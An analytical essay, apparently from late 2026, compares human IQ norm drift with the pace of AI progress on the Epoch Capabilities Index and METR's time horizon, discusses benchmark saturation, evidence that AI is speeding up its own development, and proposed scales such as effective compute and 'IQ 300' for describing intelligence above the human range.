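People's scores on intelligence tests also change over time, though slowly. In 1984 the psychologist James Flynn collected 73 studies in which the same Americans had taken an older and a newer test. They got higher IQs on the older test because its norms came from an earlier sample that had answered fewer questions correctly. The average rose by nearly 14 points from 1932 to 1978, or about 3 points a decade. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect. It was much larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, so it probably overstates any change in general intelligence. In Norway and some other countries, scores have fallen among people born since the mid-1970s.

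Test publishers correct for this drift by renorming. Editions of the Wechsler adult test have come out 11 to 26 years apart, in 1955, 1981, 1997, 2008 and 2024. Norms that are 16 years old inflate an IQ by about 5 points. That matters to someone near a cut-off, but it is small compared with the 90-point range from 55 to 145, where nearly everyone scores. At 3 points a decade, the average would take 300 years to move that far.

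AI models would outgrow their norms far sooner than people do. Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By 1 September 2026, the year's releases had scored between 142.4 and 162.5, and the frontier was rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, it rises by the full width of that range in about 17 months. The 5-point drift in old IQ norms is about a twentieth of the human range, and the AI frontier moves by a twentieth of its own range in about a month. The comparison depends on which models Epoch chooses to test, but the difference is far too large to be explained by that choice.

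### Growth rates of the index and the time horizon

The highest score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an average of about 12 points a year. Epoch's estimates for the later part of that period are higher, at 14 to 15 points a year. (Its scores for the same model can differ by a point or so between editions.)

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has grown exponentially, so progress is usually measured by its doubling time. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, most models' new horizons fell within the old margins of error, but the growth trend looked somewhat different. The table shows how much the horizon would grow in a year under three estimates.

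| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, for 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, mid-2026 | about 4 months | 8 times |
| METR, for 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |

Linear growth in the index is compatible with exponential growth in the horizon. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon. A rise of 14 points a year would therefore equal about 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

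### Why the estimates differ

The starting date matters because progress changed pace in 2024. That September, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch fits separate lines to the record-setting models of each kind, and finds a slope of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the earlier kind. The reasoning line also starts nearly 5 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. This jump steepens any single line drawn from early 2024.

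Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to early results and checked how well it predicted the next six months. A pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models, predicted best for the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and a set of mathematics tests. But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate, and these curves' five-year forecasts can still differ enormously.

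A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code for each task and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained their models for these conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models for comparison. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

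The doubling times also differ because of measurement error. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would take about 15 months to grow from 5 hours to 66. A fit that relies on a few such models can show a large acceleration that isn't real.

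The same estimate cast doubt on a forecast described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 came out weeks later, and by March Cotra, who now works at METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either.

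The uneven steps in METR's scale don't explain the acceleration in AI time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. By Lee's figures, the frontier took 21 months to go from 4 minutes (GPT-4) to 40 minutes (o1), mostly within the range where difficulty hardly rises. It then took only 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours, where difficulty rises steeply. If the 12-hour estimate is roughly right, ability accelerated even more than the time horizon did.

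### How long a hard test lasts

Benchmark developers have tried to keep ahead of AI systems by writing very difficult questions. FrontierMath Tier 4 has research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has questions by experts from over 100 fields. In ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, the test-taker has to work out the rule behind a few coloured grids.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between them |
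|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5%, March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5%, January 2025 | 74.2%, November 2026 | 22 months |

The FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. On an uncorrected test, even a model that solves every problem can score well below 100%, because it gets no credit for a correct answer when the official answer is wrong.

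Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at about 25% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.2% for a model with tools, which may account for part of the rise. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4, scored only 57.2% on the exam.

The item response model gives a rough idea of how long a test should last. Suppose a test is useful while the best score lies between 5% and 95%. The frontier's ability must rise by 2 ln(19)/a, or about 5.9/a, to cross that interval, where a is the test's discrimination. If the frontier rises by v points a year, the test lasts

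5.9 / (a × v) years

The FrontierMath scores of GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini imply a discrimination of about 0.3 per index point, so a test with that discrimination would cover about 20 points. It would last 3.3 years at the old rate of 6 points a year, but lasts 17 months at 14 points a year. A test with a wider mix of easy and hard questions has lower discrimination and lasts longer, but fewer of its questions are informative about any one model.

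### Two years of headroom

Suppose METR wanted a test that could still measure frontier models two years after they passed the 16-hour limit of its mid-2026 tasks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double six times in those two years, so the test would need tasks that take people 16 × 64 = 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. The required task length would be very different with other doubling times.

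| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Task length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 11.5 times | 184 hours, nearly five working weeks |
| 4 months | 64 times | 1,024 hours, half a working year |
| 89 days | about 295 times | about 4,700 hours, over two working years |

Even these lengths are too short if the new test needs the same margin as the old one. METR's longest tasks took about 30 hours when the longest horizon it could measure reliably was 16 hours. At the same ratio, reliably measuring a horizon of 1,024 hours would require some tasks of about 1,900 hours.

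Timing people on these tasks would also be slow and expensive. If a test had 20 tasks of 1,024 hours each, and three different professionals attempted each one, the 60 people would do about 30 years of work in total. Even if they all worked at the same time, they would need half a year, during which the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8. If each task took two working years, the horizon would grow 64-fold before the timing was finished, using up the headroom.

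METR could avoid this by asking experts to estimate the times, but nobody would then know whether a "1,000-hour task" takes 1,000 hours. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer, and some are more open-ended. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

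These results suggest that a test designer can gain headroom by making tasks less clear-cut instead of longer. However, such a test again depends on the ability of its judges.

### The frontier and the models behind it

The distance between AI systems can grow or shrink as the frontier moves. One way to measure it is to take the best open-weights model at some date and find how much earlier any model first scored at least as high. Epoch's September table gives these lags.

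| Open-weights model | Release | Index score | First model to score at least as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

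A lag of about four months therefore fairly describes mid-2026, but the lag has varied. These lags also apply only on the day of release. Kimi K3 fell further behind each time a developer released a better closed model, until a new open model replaced it.

A constant lag in months can mean a growing gap in ability. A four-month lag is a gap of 2 index points when the frontier rises by 6 points a year, and nearly 5 when it rises by 14. To stay four months behind, followers would have to speed up along with the leaders.

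The range of scores among new models appears to have narrowed. The 2023 releases in Epoch's table span 72 points, from 54.3 to 126.2, while the 2026 releases span 20 points. Much of this narrowing must come from Epoch's choice of models, since the 2023 list includes many small ones that ordinary customers hardly used. But the bottom of the range has clearly risen. Gemma 4 31B, the lowest-scoring 2026 release, almost matches o1, the best model in the world in December 2024.

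A single model improves unevenly, which neither the frontier's score nor the lag shows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The table uses the company's own results for the two versions. Its last column compares the odds of success, so that gains near the maximum score don't look small merely because few points remain.

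| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo Sim (simulated robotics) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 4.9 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | 1.5 |

In ten weeks, the model improved far more at robotics than at expert questions, so either test alone would give a misleading idea of how fast it was changing. High overall scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

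### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The main argument for faster change is that AI developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. If a better model speeds up research, its successor arrives sooner and speeds up research again. Whether progress keeps accelerating this way depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

AI's help with research shortens the time between model generations only if the speedup outweighs the extra work each new generation takes. For example, if each generation makes research 30% faster but the next takes 50% more work because researchers have already made the easier improvements, the time between generations grows by about 15% (1.5/1.3 ≈ 1.15). With the same speedup but only 20% more work, the time shrinks by about 8%.

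Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that this feedback was "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. Two months later, METR published a study of Anthropic that many people read as evidence to the contrary. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for three models better than any the company had released. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, the feedback described above.) METR concluded that, at least on easily measured tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

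The two findings are compatible because a company can double its pace once and then continue at the new speed, without self-sustaining acceleration. To refute Cunningham and colleagues, METR would have to show that the AI's help keeps increasing the pace.

Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. He argues that the internal models rule this out. The question is hard to settle from Epoch's public scores alone, because the size of the speedup depends on which model ends the period. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it rose by 16 points a year, or 1.3 times as fast. If the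 period ends 12 days later, with Claude Fable 5, the rate is 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast.

The newest public scores are some evidence of acceleration. Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data, gives the record as 174 in November 2026. Epoch's straight-line trend predicted 168 for that month, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174, so the record is at the very top of the range expected from a steady trend. But Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's September table lists the March 2023 version at 126.2, so the two sets of scores may not be fully comparable.

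Outsiders can't properly check METR's explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR admits that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The public therefore has much weaker evidence for the 80% figure than for the speed-up itself. However, METR did rule out extra computing power as the cause of the speed-up.

The estimate already matters for policy. Anthropic has promised stronger security once AI helps it make two years of progress in one. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed that line. Zvi disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's central estimate of 1.9 times. That estimate is for a different internal model, and its range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of the line. It doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, but it makes it hard to justify confidence that the line is still some way off. OpenAI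 uses a different threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more modest picture. It estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

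In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI ability is much lower and grows more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. His evidence is that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply. He says benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers because a program can mark them.

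The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success threshold. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four success rates, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, close to the pace on benchmarks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, or one doubling every 19 months. Both estimates are very rough because they extend the curve below the two-hour tasks it is based on, especially at 80%. They suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Naam's case for slow growth is therefore stronger for work that needs reliability than for work where a person can check the result and try again.

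Part of the recent growth may also have come from a gain that developers can't repeat. At first, training that rewards correct answers used a small share of their computing power, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power, unless they find better methods.

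## Describing intelligence above the human range

The IQ formula implies that nobody alive would score above about 195, so anyone who uses a higher figure, such as "IQ 300", has to explain what it means. The same applies to phrases such as "six standard deviations above the best human". Two recent proposals estimate how far an increase in computing power would move an AI system up a scale of human ability.

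### Effective compute

A new AI system can outperform an old one because its developer used more computing power in training, or because researchers found better methods. *Effective compute* combines the two into one quantity, the computing power that the old methods would have needed to match the new system's performance. If a developer uses ten times as much computing power, and better methods make each unit of it ten times as useful, effective compute grows 100-fold, or by two orders of magnitude.

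In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used this unit in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* to describe AI systems a year after AI had taken over nearly all the research at an AI company. His median guess was that better methods would multiply effective compute by a million in that year, which he equated with about five years of ordinary progress.

### The rank model and the standard-deviation model

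A developer can use a gain in effective compute to run more copies of a system, run it faster or make it more capable. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold gain could provide three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold better rank among human professionals, all at once. A system that matched the 1,000th-best software engineer would then match the 50th-best. Six such gains would give about 700 times as many copies, nearly four times the speed and a rank 64 million times better.

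A system that is already the best can't improve its rank on Earth, so Greenblatt imagines more Earths, each with its own professionals. Being ten times better in rank than the best person means matching the best person from ten Earths. He assumes AI starts the year at about the level of the tenth-best AI researcher, and perhaps the 100th-best person in similar professions. After six gains, it would roughly match the best person from a million Earths in those other professions.

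Greenblatt prefers a second model, which measures ability in standard deviations within a profession and assumes ability follows a normal curve. Each tenfold gain adds about 1.2 standard deviations, along with the same increases in copies and speed. The AI starts about one standard deviation below the best human in most research fields, so six gains, which add about 7.2, put it about six above. The table shows how quickly standard deviations exceed the range that ranks can describe in a profession of 2 million people.

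| Standard deviations above the median | Equivalent person | Times rarer than one standard deviation lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317,000th best | 3 |
| 2 | 45,500th best | 7 |
| 3 | 2,700th best | 17 |
| 4 | 63rd best | 43 |
| 5 | Best from about 2 Earths | 110 |
| 6 | Best from about 500 Earths | 290 |
| 7 | Best from about 400,000 Earths | 770 |
| 11 | Best from about 2.6 × 10^21 Earths | 40,000 |

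The best person in this profession is about five standard deviations above the median, so the bottom row is "six standard deviations above the best human". The two models roughly agree for someone 1.5 standard deviations above the median, where a gain of 1.2 standard deviations improves the person's rank about 20-fold. But for the best person in the profession, the same gain improves it about 900-fold. Under the rank model, the AI is only a little over two standard deviations above the best human after six gains.

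The models differ in how fast the share of people who could match the AI shrinks. When the number of tenfold gains doubles, the number of zeros after the decimal point in that share doubles in the rank model and roughly quadruples in the standard-deviation model.

No number of Earths would produce the person in the bottom row. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably runs out at seven to nine standard deviations above the median, because a brain has physical limits. His model assumes that whatever makes some people better at their work can be extended beyond what any brain could hold. He also describes this level more concretely, as one standard deviation above someone who exceeds the best professional by as much as the best exceeds the median. This is easier to imagine, but as with IQ, the spacing comes from the normal curve.

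### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with known human results, converting each percentile to standard deviations. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 higher on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, 1.2 higher on the LSAT and 1.9 higher on AP calculus. The average improvement was 1.2. He estimated that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which implies an improvement of about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute.

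The figure for OpenAI's reasoning models was similar. On competitive programming and a school mathematics contest, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one standard deviation better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1. Greenblatt guessed the size of the step from o1-preview to o1.

Other evidence suggests a higher figure. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to slightly above the best. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the computation, or closer to 4 per tenfold increase in computation. But he warns that timings within a single run can make progress look too fast. The final version used a larger network and seems to have needed more computation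 to reach the same levels.

Human brains suggest an even higher figure. A brain 12% larger than average goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. About 20 successive increases of 12% make something ten times larger, so a simple extrapolation gives 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase in size. Greenblatt cuts this to about 3 if a larger AI model also needs more training data. Even that may be too high, because people with larger and smaller brains also differ in other ways. *scaling laws vs individual differences* lists myelination (the insulation of nerve fibres), how well the cells' energy supply works and harmful mutations among the other influences on intelligence.

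Greenblatt calls his essay speculative and says that 1.2 means "a bit above 1" with huge error bars. He also admits to mixing two kinds of standard deviation, since the exam figures are for test-takers in general and the model is for members of a profession. If professionals vary half as much as exam-takers, for example, the same improvement equals twice as many professional standard deviations.

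He doesn't fully trust either model, but he expects the rank model to be more accurate around the level of top humans and the standard-deviation model to be more accurate above it. Measurements could test his expectation about top humans. In a profession of 2 million, going from 1,000th best to best should take 2.3 tenfold gains under the rank model and 1.3 under the standard-deviation model.

He uses Go to argue for the second half. He estimates that the best Go program that developers could now build would be three to eight tenfold gains beyond the best human, and he thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. But under the rank model, a program would equal the best player from 8,000 Earths after three gains and from 26 billion after eight. The example therefore counts against that model only if the program's lead is less than about seven gains, or if a billion Earths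 is a severe underestimate.

### IQ as the logarithm of compute

A proposal published online in 2026 gives much larger numbers, equating each tenfold gain in effective compute with about 50 IQ points, within a stated range of 25 to 100. The method compares how long an item response curve takes to rise in people and in machines.

For people, the chance of solving a typical IQ question rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. The figure is about 25 for some questions and 70 or more for others. For AI systems, scores on a typical benchmark make the same climb in about a year, during which effective compute has recently grown about tenfold. Setting the two widths equal gives

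IQ points per tenfold gain = width of the curve in IQ points / width in tenfold gains

or 50/1. The estimate is very sensitive to which tests go into it. Benchmarks take between half a tenfold gain and two, so a narrow human question and a slow benchmark give 12.5 points, while a wide question and a fast benchmark give 140.

Another problem is that the human widths are for single questions, while the AI widths are for whole benchmarks, where the mix of easy and hard questions makes scores rise more gradually. If the AI width for a single question were half a tenfold gain, the same calculation would give 100 IQ points.

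Still, the method gives "IQ 300" a meaning that doesn't depend on rarity. A mind with an IQ of 300 would solve 90% of the problems that a mind with an IQ of 250 had a 10% chance of solving, which is an 81-fold increase in the odds of success. The same relationship would hold at each of the four 50-point steps between 300 and an average person's 100. The proposal describes ten hypothetical opponents with IQs of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, each of whom reliably beats the one before. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a mind with an IQ of 300 isn't three times as intelligent as one with an IQ of 100.

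If each tenfold gain adds 50 IQ points, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 takes 18 gains. The author doubts that better processors and better algorithms can each supply more than about five, and estimates that nobody could build a mind much above IQ 2,000 even with all the resources of the solar system. These limits depend on the conversion rate. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, per tenfold gain, reaching IQ 1,000 would take 50 gains.

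### Whether the curves justify the scale

One reader objected that the way benchmarks are designed produces these curves. Developers don't release a test that AI systems already pass, they choose questions hard enough to keep the test useful for a while, and no system can score above 100%. Scores would therefore follow much the same curve however fast AI was improving.

The author replied that the choice of horizontal axis still matters. On a logarithmic scale of effective compute, the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide for benchmarks from both early and late stages of AI. This scale gives the simpler description, because on an ordinary scale the curves would be lopsided and each would be far wider than the one before.

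This reply is a good reason to plot AI progress against the logarithm of compute. It doesn't answer the objection to the figure of 50, because a designer who mixes easier and harder questions makes the curve wider and lowers the conversion rate. A simple description also doesn't prove that equal steps on the axis are equal amounts of intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that nobody has justified the assumption of equal steps behind such statements. The objection seems right if equal steps are meant as more than a convenient convention.

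The same progress looks very different under another convention. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines a language model's accuracy as 1 divided by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of compute, so a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by 12%, and a million-fold increase only doubles it.

The proposal's author later conceded that calling the logarithmic scale "IQ" was unjustified, because the most widely used IQ tests are designed to produce normally distributed scores. A scale built from item response curves may agree with IQ across the range where most people score, but the two need not agree at 300.

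### Eighteen points or fifty

Six tenfold gains add 7.2 standard deviations under Greenblatt's preferred model, or 108 points at 15 points per standard deviation. Under the other proposal, they add 300 points, or 150 to 600 across its stated range.

Greenblatt's gains also go toward extra copies and speed, which explains part of the difference. But he estimates that a developer who put everything into ability would get only about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations per gain, which would raise 108 to at most 126. He also meant his figure for a future in which AI does the research, and he thinks the present rate is probably lower.

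Scores on Maxim Lott's unpublished puzzles support the lower figure. They rose by 15 to 20 IQ points a year between early 2024 and mid-2026. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, that is close to Greenblatt's 18 points and below the bottom of the other range. On the higher estimate, the puzzle scores are a lower bound, because AI systems find some puzzles much easier than people do and others much harder, which makes the total rise slowly. This could be true, but then the only direct measurement needs a large correction to fit the higher estimate.

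The time AI takes to cross the human range is another check. Rising 90 points, from IQ 55 to 145, would take five years at 18 points a year and less than two at 50. Yudkowsky's estimate of about five years between an apparent village idiot and an apparent Einstein fits the slower rate better, though he wasn't measuring IQ.

The source of the higher estimate proposes an experiment that could settle much of this. Researchers would write new test questions, keep them unpublished, and give them to a large sample of people and to AI models with a wide range of effective compute. For each question, they would compare how steeply the chance of success rises with human IQ and with the models' effective compute. If the rise takes 50 IQ points in people, it should take one tenfold increase in effective compute at the higher rate, or 2.8 tenfold increases at Greenblatt's.

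This would remove the mismatch between single questions and whole benchmarks. But it would work only for the part of the scale where people can solve the questions, so the conversion rate between IQ and compute would still be an extrapolation above that. If the ratio varied greatly from one question to the next, there would be no single conversion rate.

### Superintelligence as a multiple of a human gap

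Some definitions use the gap in ability between two people as a unit of measurement. The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The definition still needs a unit. Suppose the median researcher makes one useful discovery a year and the best makes ten. If we subtract, the gap is nine, and an intelligence twice that gap above the best researcher would make 28 discoveries a year. If we divide, the gap is a factor of ten, and multiplying the best researcher's output by ten twice gives 1,000 a year.

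Measuring the gap in standard deviations makes the definition depend on the size of the profession. The best of 2 million people is about 4.9 standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligence must be 9.8 above the best. In a profession of 2,000, the best is only 3.3 above the median, so a superintelligence must be 6.6 above the best. If each tenfold gain adds 1.2 standard deviations, a superintelligence needs about eight such gains beyond the best human in the larger profession and between five and six in the smaller one.

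Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research uses a similar gap to make a forecast. If AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, and the next year brings five years' worth of progress, AI will cross two and a half more gaps of the same size in that year. Greenblatt puts the gap at about three standard deviations, so AI would advance another 7.5 standard deviations, close to the 7.2 from his other method. The agreement is weak support for the forecast, because he chose illustrative numbers for both the size of the gap and the time taken to cross it. If the first crossing had taken three years at the ordinary pace, the result would be five standard deviations.

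This approach would let forecasters replace the illustrative numbers with observations once AI had crossed the gap. But they would have to correct for any help AI had given with research during the crossing, or they would count the same acceleration twice.

### Scales without a human spread

A scale can also use tasks or results that stay measurable when no person can match them, so that it doesn't depend on how much people differ. METR's time horizon partly meets this description, since it measures tasks by how long they take people but doesn't use the variation between people. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* estimates that the horizon grows fivefold with each tenfold increase in training compute, although better algorithms account for an unknown part of this growth. It suggests calling a system a weak superintelligence if it has an even chance of completing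 a task that would take a person 100 years. Six fivefold increases would lengthen a 16-hour horizon to 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, but nobody can time a person on a task that long.

Tests that use open mathematical problems don't need to be timed. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. According to News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, OpenAI has announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, after 88 hours of work. Mathematicians can recognise success at something no person had managed if they can confirm the proof, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it.

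Solved problems are harder to turn into a scale. An 87-year-old problem isn't necessarily harder than a 40-year-old one, since it may have attracted less effort. Counting solved problems can also mislead, because the first system to reach a new level of difficulty may solve many of them and leave few for a slightly better successor. Once someone publishes a solution, the problem no longer tests later systems. Testers could avoid this by giving several systems the same open problems at the same time.

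A tester could instead measure how much an AI system speeds up a piece of work. Halving the time for the same work is a real factor of two. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, but Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR relied on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. "Twice as fast" there means twice as many index points a year, so the comparison holds only if the index has equal steps.

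Speed-ups are also limited when part of the work doesn't depend on intelligence. If a quarter of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, even instant thinking makes the project only four times as fast. A similar limit applies to cost. News India Times cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while 80% went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Better physicists could have saved little of that 80% unless they had also found a cheaper way to make the material. A speed-up therefore depends on the project as well as the mind working on it.

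Contests between machines have no such ceiling as long as someone can build a stronger opponent. But the resulting ratings stop corresponding to human scales, as those of chess engines have. With that example in mind, a chess-engine hobbyist commenting in *it's not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human* doubts that extrapolating IQs above 300 will give accurate predictions. Measuring how far one machine is ahead of another doesn't require converting their ratings into human ones. For that purpose, old systems can serve as standard opponents, as Hernández-Orallo proposed, provided that developers run the same version with the same tools and computing budget. "Beats the stored 2026 system in ten games out of 11" would then have a definite meaning in 2036, at least for that game.
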